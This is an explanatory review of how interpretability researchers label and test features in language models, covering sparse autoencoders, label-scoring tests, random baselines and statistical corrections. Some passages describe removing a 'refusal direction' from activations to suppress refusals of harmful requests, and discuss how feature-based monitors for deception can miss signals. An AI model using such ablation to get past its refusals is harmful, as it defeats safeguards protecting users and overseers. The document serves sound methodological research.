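# Judging interpretability findings: what evidence supports a claim about a feature's meaning, and which audience it must satisfy

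## What is claimed when a feature is given a meaning

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network arrives at its output. Developers design the training process, which sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, but they usually do not know what procedure those numbers carry out. They can record the internal values, called activations, that the network computes while it processes an input. Much of the field's work consists of finding patterns in activations and saying what the patterns mean, often in one sentence, such as "this feature represents deception" or "this is the refusal feature", where refusal means a chatbot declining a request.

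In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide interpretability work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. They complain that researchers have often treated these descriptions as conclusions when they were still hypotheses. This matters in practice because one aim of the field is to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, and an alarm that relies on a feature can miss those signs or go off wrongly if researchers have misunderstood what the feature means.

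### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers that can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a neuron, a direction in this space, or a learned unit. Someone may assign it a meaning, and the label is a short description of that meaning. Usage varies, and in *Position*, a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the field's confusion to the use of "feature" for different objects.

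Often no single label fits a neuron, because it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron or feature monosemantic if it has one meaning and polysemantic if it has several. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work as long as only a few features are present in any one input.

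If that is right, the features are hidden in the activations, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for getting them out. It is a small second network, which researchers train on the activations of the network under study. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each dᵢ is a direction, a vector of length one in the space of activations, and the set of directions is the dictionary. The number fᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present in x, and b is a constant offset. The sum is called sparse because most of the fᵢ(x) are zero for any given x. For example, the sum for a Korean legal notice might contain a large multiple of a "Korean" direction, a smaller multiple of a "legal language" direction and little else.

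The SAE computes the strengths with the formula fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)ᵢ. Here W is a table of learned weights, c is a learned offset, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. A feature fires on an input when its strength there is above zero. Training adjusts the weights and the directions to make the following quantity small, where x̂ is the rewritten version of x:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x))

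The left-hand term penalises a poor copy. The right-hand term penalises a sum that uses many features or uses them strongly, and λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term measures meaning. Researchers hope that sparse features will be interpretable, but they have to check afterwards.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. They most closely studied the one with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. They took no position on whether a model fundamentally consists of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

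Later work gives reasons for keeping that question open. A dictionary can leave a good deal out. Sharkey and colleagues report that when Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A dictionary's contents also depend on its training text. SAEs trained on chat conversations had a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text generally lacked. Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse dictionaries can score about equally well on the training objective, so a unit labelled "speech" in one may be spread over several units in another, mixed with music. And a feature need not come from an SAE. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,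 found that plain neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as SAE features do, which weakens the case for dismissing neurons.

### Where a label comes from

An SAE produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of texts or images, record how strongly the feature fires on each, and select the inputs with the highest values. A person or a language model then looks for what these inputs have in common and describes it in a few words. A program can also score how well the description predicts the feature's firing on new text.

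The procedure takes little effort, but the people using it can easily miss its errors. They tend to find concepts they already have, and they find a theme in almost anything. Sharkey and colleagues cite work from 2014 in which arbitrarily chosen directions also yielded plausible explanations. The choice of texts matters too. When Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) drew the top examples for the same directions in the language model BERT from different datasets, human annotators gave the directions very different meanings.

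In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help label SAE features that fire when a chatbot refuses. Several features received labels about harm when the examples came from a dataset of unsafe requests, but labels about the limits of the model's abilities when the examples came from a dataset that also covered other reasons to decline a request. A label of this kind describes a feature together with a set of examples, so the evidence doesn't show that the feature simply means "harm".

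### Four readings of "this is the refusal feature"

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models. Researchers usually find this direction by averaging a model's activations over a few dozen harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless prompts. The difference, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction r. Removing r from the activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

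Someone who says "this is the refusal feature" may mean at least four things: that the feature correlates with refusal, that changing it changes refusal, that changing it would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt, or that the model has no other mechanism for refusing. To separate such claims, Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not by itself justify a claim at a higher one.

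**Association.** Suppose a researcher collects prompts and records, for each one, whether the model refused (y) and the activations at some layer (h). If knowing h helps to predict y, so that p(y | h) ≠ p(y), the researcher may say that refusal is decodable from this layer, meaning that an outside program could read it from the activations. This does not show that the model represents or computes refusal there, because an earlier layer may hold some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. The harmfulness of the request is a good candidate, since studies that Joad and colleagues cite found separate features for recognising harm and for refusing.

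High accuracy from a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, also does not show how much the model relies on the information. One probe could distinguish nouns from verbs in BERT with over 97 per cent accuracy. But Elazar and colleagues (2021) found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a linguistic property and how much that property mattered to the model's word predictions.

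In an **intervention**, the researcher changes the activations and observes the output. Pearl writes do(h := h̃) for setting h to a chosen value h̃, and the researcher compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal, p(y). Ablation removes a feature or replaces it with a neutral value. For a direction r, it replaces x with x − (x · r)r, which removes the component of x along r. Steering strengthens or adds a feature by replacing x with x + αr, where α sets how much of r is added.

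If refusals rise or fall after the intervention, the researcher can claim that intervening on this direction changes refusal under the conditions tested. This is stronger evidence than an association, because changing a mere by-product of refusal would not have this effect. The result does not show that the direction is the mechanism the model normally uses, or that the effect will hold for a new type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals). The direction may also carry several concepts at once. Joshi and colleagues call what steering finds a "control handle", meaning something that has an effect when adjusted, regardless of how the model itself uses it.

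**Counterfactual.** Suppose a jailbreak prompt x₀ produced activations h₀ and a harmful answer y₀. The counterfactual question is what change to h₀ would have made the model refuse. Pearl's method is to infer from the observed run which background conditions held, change the variable, and compute the outcome with those conditions fixed. A successful answer supports a claim about this run only, because the same change may do nothing on another prompt.

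Counterfactual claims look easier to test in a neural network than in medicine, where nobody can treat the same patient twice. Researchers can run the same prompt again, overwrite the activations and read the new answer, which establishes what that edit does on that prompt. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless class most such experiments as interventions rather than counterfactuals, because overwriting activations carries out only the middle step of Pearl's procedure, the change itself. Working out the background conditions and holding them fixed requires a causal model of how the internal quantities depend on one another, which the experiment does not supply. This matters most when the claim is about concepts, as in "had the model recognised the harm, it would have refused". Supporting that claim requires knowing which internal quantities would have changed along with the recognition and which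 would have stayed the same, and researchers seldom know this.

The word "the" in "the refusal feature" suggests that the feature is the only mechanism for refusal. Whether the evidence can establish this is a question of identifiability, meaning whether it supports one answer over every rival. Even a flawless intervention can leave the question open, because showing that one direction works doesn't show whether untested directions would work too.

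Joad and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of eleven sets of prompts, which included unsafe requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. The cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. Yet steering along any of the eleven had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. In Gemma-2-9B, strong steering along any of them raised refusal to at least 92 per cent on prompts that called for it and at least 93 per cent on harmless ones. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. The one from questions that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, and the one from incomplete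 questions produced curt expressions of confusion.

Ablation separated the directions more clearly. Without the safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing unsafe requests but still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in categories unrelated to safety. On a common test pool, removing the safety direction undid between 2 and 14 per cent of refusals, depending on the model. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the large drop in safety refusals, though both results are evidence against a single mechanism. Removing a direction computed from all eleven sets together undid 70 to 87 per cent. The results therefore support a weaker version of the 2024 finding, in which the kinds of refusal share a large component but each also has something of its own. The three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the result may not apply to much larger ones.

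*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related result. In the models it covers, the directions that control refusal fill a cone with several dimensions, so there are infinitely many of them. A researcher who finds one can claim to have found a refusal direction, but not the only one.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and judged 53.5 per cent to be worded more strongly than their evidence supported. The figure is uncertain, partly because language models did the annotation and agreed with each other only moderately. The study also counted verbs such as "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims, even though many researchers use "encodes" loosely to mean that something can be decoded. Coding such conventions more leniently lowered the share to 47 per cent. The study measures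 wording, and the researchers warn against citing it as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computes, and by its plausibility, the degree to which it seems right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the two are often hard to tell apart. In one of their examples, researchers trained a small network to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. An explanation in terms of carrying digits would have been plausible, since people might do such sums that way, but not faithful.

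Labels drawn from top examples are prone to this problem because the person writing the label stops when the description seems right. A label's usefulness doesn't show that it is accurate either. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a "deception feature" that lets engineers reliably predict and steer a model's behaviour, even though "deception" may not describe what the model represents.

Readers of a finding interpret the same words differently, and they need different claims to be true. A specialist may read "the model encodes refusal" as shorthand for a successful probe, while an official who sees only the abstract may take it as an established fact about how the model works. An engineer who wants a detector needs only an association that holds on the inputs the detector will receive. Someone who must certify that a model will still refuse after an attacker deletes one direction needs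 to know what other mechanisms remain, and neither a good detector nor a successful steering experiment is enough to show that.

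## Testing whether a label predicts when the feature fires

A label implies a prediction about when the feature fires, which anyone with access to the activations can check. A feature labeled "Korean text" should fire on Korean text and not on other text. To test this, researchers give the label to a judge, usually a second language model, that has not seen the activations. The judge predicts where the feature will fire, and the researchers compare its predictions with the recorded activations. The judge can also be a person, such as an expert in the label's subject. Accurate predictions support only the claim that the feature's firing is associated with what the label describes.

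### Simulation scoring

The best-known version of the test comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. GPT-4 wrote each label from texts on which the neuron fired strongly. In a separate step it received only the label and a text, and guessed how strongly the neuron fired at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the guesses s:

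r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

The sums run over tokens, and ā and s̄ are the averages. The score is 1 if the guesses rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Most labels scored poorly. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report that only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. They add that a high score may reflect the guessing model's skill at spotting patterns as well as the quality of the label.

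Simulation is also expensive, because the judge has to produce a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimated that scoring 100,000 features token by token, with 100 texts each, would cost about $219,000 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests the paper proposed instead would cost about $6,000.

### Detection and fuzzing

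SAE features are sparse, so Paulo and colleagues reasoned that most of what a label can predict is whether the feature fires at all, and that a yes-or-no question captures this.

In detection, the judge reads the label and five short texts in shuffled order, and answers 1 for each text on which it expects the feature to fire and 0 for the others. In fuzzing, every text has some words marked. The feature fired on the marked words in some texts but not in others, and the judge says which texts are marked correctly. For example, if the label is about the "tight end" position in American football, marking "tight end" is correct and marking "about" and "men" is not.

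Paulo and colleagues scored each label on 100 texts where the feature fired and 100 where it was silent, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. They took ten firing texts from each tenth of the feature's range of strengths, so that weak firings counted as much as strong ones. For an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on the model Gemma 2 9B, the median accuracy was 76 per cent in fuzzing and 74 per cent in detection. Labels paired with features at random scored 51 per cent. They also had people rate 81 labels on a four-point scale. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

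The tests sometimes give different results for the same label. One label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 90 per cent in fuzzing but 43 per cent in detection. The judge could match the label to the word "is" when it was marked, but many sentences contain such verbs, and without marks it could not pick out the ones that would make the feature fire. Another label, about web addresses that contain a query, scored 97 per cent in fuzzing but had a simulation score of 0.19, because the judge could identify the addresses but not which part of them mattered. Paulo and colleagues therefore advise using more than one test.

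### Precision and sensitivity

A single accuracy figure mixes two properties that matter separately to anyone who wants to use the feature:

precision = (inputs where the feature fires and the label fits) / (all inputs where the feature fires)

sensitivity = (inputs where the feature fires and the label fits) / (all inputs where the label fits)

Suppose a feature has the label "deception", and someone counts how it behaves on 100,000 tokens. The numbers are invented.

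| | Label fits | Label does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Feature is silent | 1,200 | 97,800 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 800/1,000, or 80 per cent. Sensitivity is 800/2,000, or 40 per cent. An alarm based on this feature would be right four out of five times it went off, but it would miss 60 per cent of the deceptive tokens.

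Now suppose a researcher runs a detection test on equal numbers of firing and silent tokens, with a judge that applies the label perfectly. The judge is right on 80 per cent of the firing tokens and 98.8 per cent of the silent ones (97,800 out of 99,000). The average is about 89 per cent, which makes the label look good. The 1,200 silent tokens that the judge gets wrong hardly affect the result, because a sample of 100 silent tokens will contain about one of them.

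Correlation has the same weakness. If the label and the firing are each scored 0 or 1, their correlation is 0.56 over all 100,000 tokens but 0.80 in the balanced sample. Computing sensitivity from the balanced sample is even worse, because the feature fires on 800 of the roughly 812 tokens that fit the label in that sample, or 99 per cent. To measure sensitivity, a researcher has to either collect inputs that fit the label and count how many make the feature fire, or reweight the sample to natural frequencies.

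Readers can easily read too much into published scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and concludes that most of its labels are faithful. These scores show that the labels help a judge tell text where the feature fires from text where it doesn't, but they don't show how much of the text that fits a label fails to activate the feature.

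Choosing silent texts at random also makes the test too easy. Most features fire on less than 0.1 per cent of the data, so a random silent text usually has nothing to do with the label. If a feature fires on a word only in certain contexts, a random sample will seldom contain that word in other contexts, so the test cannot show whether the context matters. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking silent texts from inputs on which similar features fire, which would test whether the label can separate close cases.

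### Why the strongest examples mislead

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that labels based on top examples can be badly wrong. They ran BERT on sentences from four collections and looked at the ten in each that most activated a given neuron in its final layer. For neuron 221, each collection on its own would have supported a confident label, but the pattern changed from one collection to another. The top Quora questions asked what a song meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, while those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

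Annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top examples for neurons, and in 14 per cent of the random sets. But they found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets of top examples for randomly chosen directions. Across the four collections, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

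Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a topic, whether or not the direction represents that topic. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the furthest sentences differ between collections. Finally, some people see patterns more readily than others. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

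Some directions kept part of their meaning across datasets. For 1.9 per cent of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer in all four datasets as the neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of pairs showed such a trend, so most trends did not carry over. The study recommends testing a label on several datasets.

Unlike BERT's neurons, SAE features do not fire on most text, and they may be less prone to this illusion. Paulo and colleagues still found a milder form of it. Using only the examples where one feature fired most strongly, their labelling model described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. The feature also fired on "buff" and on the name Buffy. A label written from examples across the whole range of strengths included these, and detection accuracy rose from 74 to 93 per cent. Sampling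 the whole range improved scores on average, but not for every feature. For one that responded to food and leftovers, it gave a vague label about prepositions and articles with 54 per cent accuracy, while the strongest examples gave a label with the right idea and 89 per cent accuracy.

### An audit of GPT-4's neuron labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked how reliable a high simulation score is. They count about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, more than Feldhus and Kopf do. They picked 300 of these neurons at random and built two sets of sentences for each.

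For one set, the language model GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. The neuron fired on 64 per cent of them, which is its sensitivity. For the other set, the researchers searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fired. GPT-3.5 judged that half of these fit the label, so precision was 50 per cent. (Huang and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as the predictor and the firing as the truth.) For instance, the neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

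The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, was 0.56. It was zero when labels were paired with neurons at random, so GPT-4's labels did contain information. But among these 300 neurons, the simulation score barely correlated with the F1 score (−0.1), so it did not indicate which labels were better.

Bills and colleagues computed the simulation score from ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but the error can show up only if one of the five random texts contains that year. If a share p of all texts contains it, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. If one text in 10,000 contains "2001", the error would show up in about one of every 2,000 tests.

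Vague wording in the labels is part of the problem. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to". One of them covers pizza "and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether cheese or other Italian dishes count. Huang and colleagues left out ambiguous sentences, but any measured precision still depends on how strictly the judge reads the label.

They also tested the labels by intervention. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons encode the year, giving them the values they have when the prompt mentions 2000 should change the answer to 2001. The researchers designed tasks like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places. In each task they swapped the values of a growing share of neurons, starting with those whose labels matched the concept and had the highest scores. On most tasks this worked about as well as swapping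 neurons picked at random, so the labels gave almost no help in choosing which neurons to edit. Only the labels about numbers did better.

Inaccurate labels may not fully explain that result, because even an accurate label for one neuron gives little control over the output if the concept is spread across many. The swaps worked much better when Huang and colleagues instead chose neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs. In the first layer, a fifth of the neurons chosen this way accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. That is still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers could not change the model's behaviour through a single neuron in any task.

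### Tests that need no label

A low score on any of these tests may mean either that the label is a bad description of a feature with a clear meaning, or that the feature has no clear meaning. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing the feature without the label.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) used an intruder test in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. The judge sees five short texts. The feature fires on four of them, all from the same tenth of its range of strengths. It does not fire on the fifth, the intruder, which comes from texts that make other features fire. Marks highlight the words on which the feature fires in the four texts, and random words in the intruder. The judge has to find the intruder, and guessing at random is right 20 per cent of the time.

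The two researchers served as the human judges for 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. Their scores averaged 65 per cent overall and 78 per cent when the texts came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85, though its scores were generally lower. Because the test covered few features and the judges were experts, the result mainly supports using a language model in place of a person for this test.

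In a variant of the test, the feature fires on all five texts, and the intruder differs only in how strongly it fires. When one text from the weakest tenth of firings was placed among four from the strongest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. If most features were simple switches with one meaning, the model would have done no better than guessing. Weak and strong firings therefore often differ in content, which is another reason to distrust a label based only on the strongest.

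A feature can pass the intruder test and still fail to fire on most of the inputs it should, because the test uses only texts on which the feature fires and one unrelated text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fire on the inputs they should, again without a label. For each feature, they collected 15 text snippets on which it fired and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

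They applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the model Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 were common enough to test and still fired on shortened snippets. Among these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability. Most of the 1,347 were also sensitive, but 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth, although these features would look excellent to anyone who read only their examples.

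Some features may have failed to fire because GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations of their real examples. To check, annotators compared 62 of the failed texts with the real examples, without knowing which kind of text they were rating. They rated 79 per cent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, against 83 per cent of the texts on which the feature did fire. The failures therefore came from the features rather than from poor imitations.

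Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues point to one known cause, which Chanin and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption. Training rewards using fewer features at once, so if a dictionary has both a "maths" feature and an "algebra" feature, the maths feature may not fire on algebra.

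These figures probably overstate how well people's labels predict when features fire. The new texts closely resemble the examples, whereas a label in words is often broader. A feature labelled "harmful requests" whose examples are all requests for weapons could score 1.0 here and still not fire on most harmful requests. The selection also favours common features that need little context.

### What current practice does about these faults

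Feldhus and Kopf report that newer studies more often test separately whether a feature fires only on what its label describes and whether it fires on everything the label describes, and that some also add interventions. They also list eleven studies that use the older method of scoring labels by simulation, or something close to it, and note that most automated measures still rely on correlation.

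Other work tries to improve the labels. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) allows a neuron to have several labels, between two and six on average depending on the model and layer, and repeatedly revises each one against activations on text set aside for this purpose. The revisions raised the correlation with the real activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. Using several labels addresses the problem of neurons with several meanings, but the target is still a correlation, which can be high when sensitivity is low.

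A more basic question is whether a label would get the same score twice. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated four tests on SAE features while changing one part of the procedure at a time. The fourth test, purity, measures whether a feature's high activations go only to texts that fit the label. They summarise stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

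ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. These are their results for the model Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
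| Model that writes the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Results for a model with 8 billion parameters were similar. Detection was the most stable test overall and fuzzing the least reliable, although Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings. Some of the instability across text collections may reflect real differences between the collections, since a feature can be specific to computer code, for example. That would not explain instability between random samples from the same collection. A low value can also occur when all the features are about equally interpretable, because there is then little difference between them to measure.

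Mean detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But with a new random draw, the ten features that scored highest in simulation, detection or purity overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as expected by chance, or less. A claim about "the deception feature" therefore depends on a single feature's score, which can be mostly luck even when the average over hundreds of features is fairly stable.

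Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers repeat the scoring with several random draws before interpreting a score. They advise caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the overlap between the top features is less than twice what chance would give. They also ask researchers to report the text collection, how the examples were chosen, the number of draws, the model that wrote the labels and at least one measure of stability. They present this as a minimum condition for comparing scores. Meeting it does not make a test valid. For example, the invented "deception" feature would score about 89 per cent in a balanced detection test on repeated large draws, but its sensitivity would still be 40 per cent.

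## Checking a finding against chance and against a second analysis

A label can accurately predict when a feature fires, every time the test is repeated, even though the model never learned the thing the label describes. Researchers check for this with a random baseline, running the same analysis on a network or an SAE with random parts to see what score it gets. They can also analyse the trained model again with one arbitrary choice changed, to see whether the same feature reappears.

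### How many features pass by luck

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. A scan records thousands of spots, and the analysis tested them all without correcting for the number of tests.

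A search through an SAE dictionary carries the same risk. Suppose a researcher looks for a deception feature among 16,384 features by testing whether each one fires more on deceptive text than on honest text. The researcher counts a feature as a hit if luck alone would produce a difference that large at most 1 per cent of the time. Even if no feature in the dictionary has anything to do with deception, the researcher should expect 16,384 × 0.01, or about 164, hits.

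The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.01/16,384, or about 0.0000006, which keeps the chance of even one false hit in the whole dictionary to at most 1 per cent. However, many real but modest effects also fail to meet this threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. Each test gives a p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as extreme. The researcher decides what share q of false hits to tolerate, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which

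p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

The first k features count as hits. On average, at most a share q of them will be false if the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

For example, if 100 features really respond to deception and the uncorrected test finds 80 of them, it also flags about 163 of the others, so two-thirds of its 243 hits are false. If the procedure with q = 0.1 accepts 80 features, its cut-off is a p-value of about 0.0005, and on average no more than about 8 of the 80 should be false. Either correction works only if the researcher counts every test, including those on layers, dictionaries and concepts that produced no finding. Readers of the finished paper usually cannot see those unsuccessful tests.

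### Comparison with an untrained network

Correcting for multiple tests would have removed the salmon's apparent brain activity. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a deeper problem, and illustrate it with a BERT model with random weights. They ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance on held-out sentences.

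Some of these correlations may be due to chance. But a network with random weights still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe may be able to detect "awful" or "wonderful" from the network's activations. Such a correlation is real and can survive any correction for chance, but it comes from the text and not from anything the network learned in training.

They therefore propose using randomised networks as the standard of comparison. The researcher computes a score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, repeats the whole analysis on B copies with random weights, and calculates

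p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies (B = 20), as in their experiments, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a finding passes at the 5 per cent level only if the trained network beats every copy.

On 1,000 IMDb sentences, sentiment probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. In Pythia-160M, probes for the location of named places clearly beat the baseline in the final layers. The sentiment result does not prove that trained BERT lacks information about sentiment, because a test with only 20 copies is coarse and BERT's advantage over the copies grew in the later layers.

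Twenty copies are also too few for testing a whole dictionary feature by feature. To reach the Bonferroni threshold above, a researcher would need more than 1.6 million copies. A common statistical method that needs fewer copies compares the best feature in the trained network with the best feature in each random copy. Every search then has the same number of chances to find a good feature by chance, and 99 copies are enough for a test at the 1 per cent level.

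### Label scores on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of check to SAEs. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made three untrained versions of each. One had the weights from before training. Another had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third also had random weights of this kind but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input. As a control, they also ran the trained network with fresh noise in place of every token's vector, so it received no usable information about the text.

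They trained SAEs on each version, sampled 100 features per SAE, had a language model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar. In the smallest models, the untrained versions scored worse. This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores separated trained from random one-layer networks.

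The features differed more between trained and untrained models than the scores did. For each feature, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ, where pᵥ is the share of the feature's total activation in its top examples that fell on token v. Entropy is zero if the feature fires on a single token and grows as its firing spreads over more tokens. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In the untrained models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

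This may explain why the scores were so similar. A random network usually keeps different tokens apart, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on one word, and a label naming that word is correct. The score accurately measures how well the label fits, but it doesn't measure whether training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues stress that they are not claiming SAEs miss what trained models have learned. They cite a chess study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because each of its concepts, like each of its words, turns up rarely, so sparse features and meaningful ones tend to coincide even before training.

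### SAEs with known answers and frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. They measured the quality of the copy by explained variance:

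explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̂ is the SAE's copy of x and x̄ is the average of all the vectors. A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy no better than the average scores 0.

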